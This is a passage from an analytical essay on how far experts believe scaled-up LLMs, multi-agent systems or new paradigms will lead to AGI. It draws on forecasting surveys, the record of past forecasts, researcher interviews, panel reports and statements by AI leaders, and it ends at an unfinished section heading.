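The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers responses collected from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. For one question, they forecast what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that each item on a list was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. The answers are again forecasts of colleagues' opinions. They also concern whichever systems are best in 2030, which may not be LLMs. A panelist who expected memory to stop being a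 serious limitation could have been thinking of larger LLMs, or of a new design that replaces them.

The written explanations may be more useful, because respondents can say why they chose an early or late date. Experts alone wrote more than 460,000 words in the first three waves. But people write what comes to mind, so counting how many mention multi-agent systems would not show how many think such systems are necessary for AGI.

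Later waves covered other subjects. The ninth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy. The tenth, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered health, wealth and happiness. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists forecast the same outcome several times, each time assuming a different pace of AI progress. For example, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. This method would also suit the question of whether AGI will come from decentralised systems or scaled-up language models.

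The institute could ask about AGI in the same way. Panelists would first give the probability that scaling a single LLM is enough, then a date assuming it is and a date assuming it is not. Those answers would distinguish the two imaginary researchers who both said 50% by 2040.

### How long a new paradigm might take

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI will arrive much later if it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, then estimates the wait for something as new as LLMs were. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last.

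The calculation needs only one number, the age of the current method, *a*. Suppose that the method will be the leading one for T years in total and that today is a random moment in that period. The fraction of the period that has already passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait for the next method is longer than *t* years if T is greater than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/T is smaller than a/(a + t). The chance that a number picked evenly between 0 and 1 is smaller than a/(a + t) is a/(a + t) itself, so:

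P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t)

The transformer design behind LLMs dates from 2017 and was nine years old when Alexander wrote. If AGI needs another advance that large, the probability of waiting more than t years for one is 9/(9 + t), which gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of one within three years. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years and there is a 25% chance of one within about five.

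So a person can consistently believe that AGI needs a new paradigm and that it may be close. By the same formula, the chance of a successor to LLMs within five years is 5/14, or about 36%. This makes it easier to understand the position of Hassabis, and of the Cybernews respondents who expected both a breakthrough and AGI within five years. To think AGI likely in that time, they would still have to put the chance of a successor higher than 36%.

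The weakest part of the calculation is the choice of starting point. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, and each of them gives a different answer:

| If AGI needs an advance as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in LLMs (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
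| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The formula does not determine which row is correct, which is most of what sceptics and supporters of LLMs disagree about. It also has a very long tail, giving a nine-year-old method a 10% chance of lasting another 81 years.

Other estimates based on general historical patterns have given very different results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared older forecasts of AGI and similarly powerful AI. The pattern-based model it rated best had a median date after 2100, while a model it preferred among those based on specific causes of progress had a median of 2052.

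Today may not be a random moment in the life of the LLM either. Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI is starting to help them. He rejects the objection that the easiest discoveries have already been made, on the grounds that growing research fields have tended to produce advances at a roughly constant rate. He also suggests that the delay between inventing a method and making full use of it may now be shorter. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went on scaling up, and companies now have the computing power ready.

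His assumption that one new paradigm would be enough is more open to objection. The next major method might greatly improve AI but still fall short of AGI, as sceptics think LLMs will, and the wait for a new paradigm would then start again. The formula gives a 59% chance of a successor to LLMs by 2039, but the median expert's answers in the LEAP forecast imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. This suggests that the typical expert either expects some further delay of this kind or doubts that a successor will arrive as soon as the formula implies.

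Alexander also argues that companies will risk little on new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, but will quickly try the available alternatives if that improvement stops, so progress would barely pause. But LLMs could keep improving and earning money for many years without becoming general. The same incentive would then delay the research that AGI needs, and AGI could take longer to arrive than the age of the transformer suggests.

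## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasts of AGI by 2050 can't be checked for years, but forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions about AI's performance on exams, programming tests and open problems in mathematics, and many of those results are now known. Most of these forecasters underestimated AI, although one large group's predictions for 2025 were close.

### Predictions from 2022

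In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament with 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
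|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A 25% forecast is not a mistake just because the event happens, but here all four events happened. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a 0.2% chance of this, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000. Assuming independence overstates the error, because a general speed-up in AI would raise every score at once. Even without that assumption, the chance of all four could be no higher than that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters.

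The forecasters were far too optimistic about at least one technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Predictions for 2025

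Forecasts made only one year ahead turned out much better. Epoch AI and two partner organisations reviewed the answers of 421 people who had predicted how AI would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
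| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too high for SWE-Bench Verified. It was 20 points too low for Cybench and about half the true figure for revenue. Some forecasts were easier than they look in the table. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%, so anyone who knew about o3 only had to predict a rise from 24% to 40%.

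The participants were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The better results may therefore reflect their greater optimism as well as the shorter period.

Within the group, however, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ in this way. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had no clear connection with beliefs about the long-term risks. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

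### What the LEAP experts expected

LEAP's experts were more senior, and some of their one-year forecasts were much too low. In late 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that the section then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026. That makes the error less dramatic, but the median expert had expected it to take until the end of 2030 to reach that score.

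A forecast from spring 2026 was closer. It concerned the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 80% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 80%. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

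When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours. In 18 days, the record had risen by about 84% of the increase expected by the end of the year. With more than seven months left, the forecast looked likely to be too low.

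Time horizons vary greatly with the required success rate, so comparisons between them need care. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours for 50% success, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Two months later, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, but this was also for 50% success and on a new set of harder tasks, so neither figure can settle the forecast of 3.4 hours.

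The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more, according to Murphy and colleagues. The fourth tier is much harder, and the best score on it in July 2025 was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The forecast covered only the easier tiers, but a model that can solve nearly all the hardest problems should easily reach 75% on those, more than four years early.

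### The Millennium Prize Problems

Another LEAP question comes closer to testing opinions about the route to AGI. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave 30% or less and a quarter gave 81% or more.

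Many of these forecasters disagreed about LLMs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their written explanations. Those with low forecasts frequently argued that the LLM paradigm could not do this kind of work. Several wanted "entirely new architectures", and some mentioned combining neural networks with symbolic AI. Most of those with high forecasts thought gradual improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and help from mathematicians. They often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half.

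In September 2026, OpenAI solved the problem Hassabis had in mind, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had written about 17 million lines of Lean with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. Two independent groups checked the proof and declared their "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

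The claim that LLMs could never do it was proved wrong within about 14 months. The forecast of 60% by 2040 was a probability, so a single event cannot show whether it was a bad forecast.

Even in 2026, few people expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) poses a stricter question, which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median of its 17 forecasters in June 2026 was December 2035.

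Some of the low forecasts on LEAP's question reflected its resolution rule rather than views about AI. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The proofs of 2026 cannot meet the rule before late 2028, so people who gave almost no chance for 2027 will probably score well, whatever they thought of LLMs. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and its president told the BBC that the rules date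 from "a pre-AI era".

Many doubters had argued that the Millennium problems need deep new concepts and that LLMs cannot produce them. The Riemann proof means at least one of those beliefs must be wrong, but nobody knows which. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to check the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know it is correct but not what it is. James Maynard of the University of Oxford thought it too early to say how far it relies on existing techniques. If it turns out to combine known ideas cleverly, sceptics could still hold that LLMs do not invent concepts, but they would have to accept that AI can solve the most famous problem in mathematics without doing so.

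### Which ingredient made the difference

The systems that beat the forecasts combined larger models with reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning, software tools and often other agents, so their results don't show that scaling alone was enough. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes used up to 10,000 agents over 88 hours and produced a formal proof in Lean. People who expect AGI from larger LLMs, from groups of agents or from hybrids with symbolic AI can each cite part of that system as support.

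The Riemann proof is just as hard to assign to one camp. International Business Times reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which Claude could not prove the hypothesis but found a smaller new result. A better model probably explains part of the later success. But the human guidance, tools and computing power may have changed too, and researchers would have to vary these factors one at a time to measure each one's effect.

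With access to internal data from August to October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considered that percentage very uncertain. The public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it.

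Specialists also underestimated this acceleration. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Computing power may still account for much of the underlying progress, since METR's finding is only about why progress sped up. But the finding makes the usual survey question harder to answer. If LLMs help researchers discover the method that produces AGI, both the people who said current methods were insufficient and the people who said LLMs would lead to AGI will have been right.

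The forecasting record counts against some doubts about LLMs much more than others. Predictions that LLM-based systems could never do a specific task have often been wrong. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, which is a different claim that no benchmark or proof has tested.

### Whether the results extend to ordinary work

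Sceptics also reply that solving exam questions and proving theorems is not general intelligence. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas many real tasks depend on other people and have goals that change. METR agrees that its time horizons do not show how much of a job AI can do. Its tasks suit somebody with little background knowledge, such as a new employee, and it found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Understanding AI suggests that a system could in principle solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

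Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports this view with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* had implied. Zvi, however, reads METR's report on Anthropic as putting progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both could be right, because Naam measures the length of messy tasks at one company, while the Anthropic figure measures improvement on tasks with clear answers.

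The best available test of the sceptics' reply is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

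A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent progress is confined to mathematics and code. It also weakens the argument that benchmark scores rise while useful abilities barely change. But freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already decided what they want and the worker needs to know little about the client's organisation. The best agent still falls short on nearly 59% of these projects, and LEAP's definition of AGI sets a much higher standard because it covers nearly all non-physical work.

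## Interviews, panel reports and public statements

A survey records which answer a researcher chose, but rarely why they chose it or what would change their mind. Interviewers can ask about both, but they usually reach only a few dozen people, so interviews are more useful for understanding a view than for estimating how many researchers hold it.

### Interviews with 25 researchers in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviews covered AI that can contribute meaningfully to building the most advanced models. This is narrower than AGI, since a system could design better LLMs and still be unable to run a law office. But the interviewers also asked whether there was a clear path from today's methods to such AI, which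 is close to asking whether those methods are sufficient.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 (14%) agreed to take part. Seven came from a search for papers on self-improving AI, eight from workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study, so people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Nine participants worked at universities and seven at leading AI companies. Four had left such companies, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Field and colleagues describe all 25 as leading researchers, although five were PhD students.

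Field read the transcripts and identified the main themes alone. The team had Claude sort participants into camps, one transcript at a time, with "unsure" as an option. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employed some of the participants. This may not have affected the sorting, but the team did not measure how often a second reader would have agreed with either Field or Claude.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new concepts would overcome. One group had seven people and the other nine, so recruiting two or three different people could have changed this result. The much larger LEAP panel found only small differences between academics and industry staff, though few of its members worked at the leading companies.

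Individual answers didn't always fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because much of it could become a huge automated search through possible model settings. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-changing ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. Yet the same student, whom most surveys would have recorded simply as a doubter, expected AI to discover much more efficient ways of pre-training within one or two years.

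Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought ideas were easy to produce but hard to judge. A researcher at a leading company similarly said that a model must be able to rank its own answers before it can improve itself. People who disagreed about the path to AGI therefore partly agreed about what would settle the question. The proofs of 2026 don't settle it, because Lean could check whether each proof was valid but not whether an idea was worth pursuing.

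The interview guide also had a follow-up question on whether participants expected the change to come from LLMs, several systems together or a new paradigm. This is almost exactly the choice that most surveys leave out. The interviewers asked follow-up questions only when they seemed useful, and Field and colleagues report no answers to this one. They also promised participants that they would delete the transcripts once the research was complete, so any answers may be lost.

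The published results only hint at an answer. Seventeen participants described AI progressing from a coding assistant to an independent researcher, which sounds like an extension of today's LLM agents but could involve one agent or thousands. A startup founder argued that a model with uneven abilities might get stuck when improving itself, because it would be weak at some of the necessary steps. Tomašev and colleagues would reply that other agents could do those steps. The founder instead looked for a sign that single models were becoming less uneven.

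### What 97 researchers said in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, ran a larger set of interviews in February and March 2022. Of the 97 participants, 92 came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences. In one typical interview, Gates mentioned that current methods might scale up to very general systems or might hit a limit that required a paradigm shift. Gates then asked whether and when such systems would exist, "regardless of how we get there". The interviews therefore do not show how many participants held each view about the route.

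Some interview participants held their opinions loosely. At some point in the conversation, 73 said that such systems would exist and 30 said that they would not, including nine who gave both answers. The most common reason for answering "never" was that participants could not see it happening based on current progress. The interviews took place some months before ChatGPT was released.

Long interviews can also change the opinions they are meant to record. When Gates's team contacted participants five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people invited from the conference lists agreed to talk, which favoured "friendly, sociable people" with time to spare.

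### How expert panels word the disagreement

Expert panels write for governments and have to describe a whole field, including its disagreements. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a dispute over whether scaling and refining existing techniques will be enough for rapid progress or whether substantial progress will need new research breakthroughs.

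Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes "substantial disagreement" about whether developers can reach broadly human-level AI by scaling and by "refining and combining existing techniques". The word "combining" widens the question, because it groups people who expect AGI from one very large LLM with people who expect it from LLMs that have better memory, use symbolic tools and work in teams.

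The 2025 edition also gives each side's reasons. Supporters of scaling point to the consistency of the scaling laws and to limitations that larger models have already overcome, such as GPT-1's frequent failure to write a coherent paragraph. Critics reply that the models rely at least partly on memorised patterns and lack common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. One model had learned the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" but could not always name the ninth chancellor when asked. Critics think the problem may lie in deep learning as a whole, in which case a network of LLMs would have it too.

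In the 2026 edition, the panel focused more on how fast AI might improve by 2030. It set out four scenarios, from a complete stall to systems comparable to human remote workers, and found little agreement about which was most likely. Even the fastest scenario combines more scaling with significant new algorithms and help from AI in the research, so it is not a forecast that scaling alone will succeed.

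None of these editions gives the number of experts who hold each view. "Some argue" and "others contend" would be accurate whether experts were evenly divided or 95% were on one side. A panel with around a hundred contributors has good reason to choose wording that nobody will object to.

The newest panel report, published in November 2026, is from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford, which publishes one every five years. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions, including that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". According to the panel, this is moving the leading work towards reasoning and towards using more computing power when a model answers.

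Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described the same conclusion as "running out of road", which is a stronger claim. A shortage of data and chips makes bigger models harder to build, but those models could still perform better. Using more computing power for each answer is also scaling in the broader sense. The panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. None of its 12 conclusions is about which kind of system will become AGI.

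AAAI followed its 2025 report with a series of video discussions. Francesca Rossi moderated the one on AGI, which AIhub published in December 2025. The panellists were Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind took part. In June, AIhub (2026) published a separate discussion of AI agents that covered the history of multi-agent systems. AAAI treated AGI and multi-agent systems as different subjects, as it had in its survey.

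### "Cannot", "not alone" and "one or two more breakthroughs"

Individual researchers speak more bluntly than panels, and those who doubt LLMs do not all have the same doubts. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, describes Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis as agreeing, at the World Economic Forum in January, that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun said, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", but Hassabis, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, said only that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs".

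LeCun himself had made a weaker claim before he left Meta in November 2025. As Transformer quotes him, human-level AI would not come "just by scaling LLMs". These claims have very different implications for AGI that consists of many agents:

| Claim | Example | What would disprove it | Could a team of LLM agents become AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs cannot lead to AGI | LeCun, January 2026 | An AGI built from LLMs | No |
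| Scaling LLMs is not enough by itself | LeCun, 2025 | An LLM that becomes AGI through size, data and computing power alone | Yes |
| AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs | Hassabis, January 2026 | Nothing, because he said "maybe" | Yes, possibly with help from a breakthrough |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is also hard to place among those who reject LLMs. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the age of research had now returned, "just with big computers". He meant that the next gains would need new ideas, but those ideas could still be ways to improve LLMs.

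Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, argues that the scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's Law for computer chips, and can end in the same way. The study by Field and colleagues mentions François Chollet, another well-known sceptic, for a 2018 essay in which he argued that limits and diminishing returns would prevent AI from rapidly improving itself beyond human understanding. A person could accept that argument and still expect scaled-up LLMs to reach AGI slowly.

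On the other side, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted at Davos that AI would take over everything software developers do within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", according to the trade publication R&D World. He meant how close AGI was, not how likely, and there is no agreed scale for such a figure. He expected AGI within a couple of years, with abilities that would still be uneven but cover almost any intellectual task done on a computer.

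Hassabis's stricter definition also requires the creativity to propose a major scientific conjecture, not just prove one. Brockman and Hassabis could therefore disagree in 2028 about whether a given system was AGI, even if they had expected the same progress.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have changed his emphasis. In January 2025 he wrote, as quoted by the investment firm BOND, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". About 14 months later he bet that there was "another new architecture to find", one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM, an earlier type of network for processing text. He suggested using AI to help find it.

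Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this remark as an admission of defeat, but in the words he quotes, Altman predicted a better architecture without saying that AGI depended on it. The remark does show that the head of the company most closely associated with scaling did not expect the transformer to be the last major design. Marcus also cites Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI "was not built right" as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. This is weaker evidence, because a company can fail at a method that works for others.

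Hassabis changed his dates more clearly. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, which meant 2031 at the earliest. By October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. The other statements quoted here date from spring 2026 or earlier, before the proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, so they may no longer reflect the speakers' opinions.

### What the sceptics would build instead

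The alternatives that famous sceptics propose are mostly new kinds of single model. Transformer lists three: world models, pure reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI. LeCun's plan uses the first two. One part would learn a compressed, abstract description of the world by observing it, without having to predict every word or pixel. The other would act, observe the consequences and apply what it learned to new situations. A robot running an early version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. The two parts would train each other and act as one agent, so the design is not a decentralised system.

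Marcus comes closer to the idea of many systems. He argues that a mind has different parts that work in different ways, and that an LLM reproduces only one of them. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. A large collection of such specialised systems would resemble the AI services that Drexler described. But Marcus is arguing for variety among the parts, which a modular system with one designer and one controller could still have. He also doubts that AGI is the right goal at present.

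Experts who agree that LLMs are limited can still disagree deeply about what should replace them. R&D World reports that Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, "publicly reversed course" when he praised Marcus for exposing the limitations of LLMs. The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because Sutton's essay defended general methods that use a lot of computing power, of which LLMs are only one. Sutton also distrusts hand-crafted symbolic elements, while Marcus wants hybrid systems that include them. A survey would count both as sceptics of LLMs, although they would build very different systems.

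Of the people named here, Brockman has the clearest opinion on whether there should be one model or many. He said that speech, images and text are "all kind of one model", which developers adjust slightly for each use. OpenAI had pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because Sora used a separate branch of technology and the company could not easily sustain two branches with limited computing power. Tomašev and colleagues also argue from cost but conclude that businesses will prefer many cheap specialists. Brockman's argument concerns the cost to a laboratory of developing several kinds of model, while theirs concerns the cost to customers of using the largest model for every small job. A market full of cheap agents that all run on versions of one model would be consistent with both arguments.

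Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI already existed if an agent that creates a briefly popular billion-dollar app counts. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, a rare public comment on whether large numbers of agents can make up for the limits of each one. He was speaking in passing about the agents of early 2026 and gave no argument, but any supporter of patchwork AGI has to answer the doubt he expressed.

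### Counting famous names

IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse* is a 2023 scorecard of 22 prominent figures. The magazine's editors searched news articles, social media and books for these people's opinions, then used their "best judgment" to give each person a yes, no or maybe. They invited anyone they had misrepresented to complain. According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, eight of the 22 thought that LLMs could lead to AGI.

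Eight out of 22 is 36%, but the percentage means little. The editors chose people for their prominence, and replacing three of them could change the figure by almost 14 percentage points. The other 14 were not necessarily opposed, since "maybe" was one of the options. Choosing prominent people may also favour those with strong opinions. The scorecard includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, and Rodney Brooks, who thought AGI was no closer than it had been 30 years earlier.

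Sorting people into "yes", "no" and "maybe" also removes the most important distinctions. In January 2026, for example, Hassabis said that AGI may need only one or two breakthroughs beyond today's systems, which could count as "yes", but he also called those systems "nowhere near" AGI, which sounds like "no". "Maybe" would be reasonable, but it would group him with people who had no opinion.

### Money, careers and new companies

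Companies that sell LLMs benefit when people believe that AGI is near. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that AI firms have made this claim central to their pitch to investors. It says they constantly promise AGI within months or weeks, which exaggerates what Amodei and Brockman said, since both spoke in years. But the startup founder in the study by Field and colleagues did describe financial pressure, saying that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations to do so.

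Academics have other incentives. AAAI (2025) describes how AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and the field learned to avoid speculating about the future. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought this caution had become a habit. A professor called scepticism a cultural norm in academia, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of rapidly self-improving AI risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics might also fear for their funding. If these interviewees are right, some academics may sound more doubtful in public than they are in private.

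Company staff also have better access to evidence. A former employee of a leading laboratory said that people there had watched one objection after another be proved wrong. That experience could also make them overconfident, because the next objection may be right even if the earlier ones were wrong. Interviewees at the laboratories also described the selection effect that Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested, in which strong believers leave universities for the companies. The two groups would then differ even if neither job changed anyone's mind.

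Critics of LLMs have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on predicting that scaling will disappoint. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, a company that will be worth far more if world models succeed where LLMs fail, but he had promoted alternative designs for years before he had this financial interest. He also said that Meta's exclusive focus on LLMs contributed to his decision to leave, and giving up a senior position for that reason is better evidence of conviction than an interview.

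Several other researchers have left leading AI companies to look for alternatives, and most of their startups work on world models or reinforcement learning. This shows that they think these methods are worth trying, but they may not expect them to succeed. For example, investors who put $1 billion into a new kind of model, and would receive $50 billion if it worked, would break even on average with a 2% chance of success. A founder who thinks LLMs are 90% likely to reach AGI first could still reasonably start such a company.

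Large companies can afford to pursue several routes to AGI at once. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world" while continuing to develop Gemini, and some of its researchers wrote the patchwork paper. Its spending is therefore a poor guide to which route its leaders think most likely.

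## Why consensus is hard to measure

Company spending and famous researchers' statements don't show how common an opinion is, so any claim of consensus has to rest on surveys. But the wording of a survey question can move the average forecast by decades, and the result also depends on who replies and when. People can also change the meaning of a sound result when they summarise it.

### Small changes of wording

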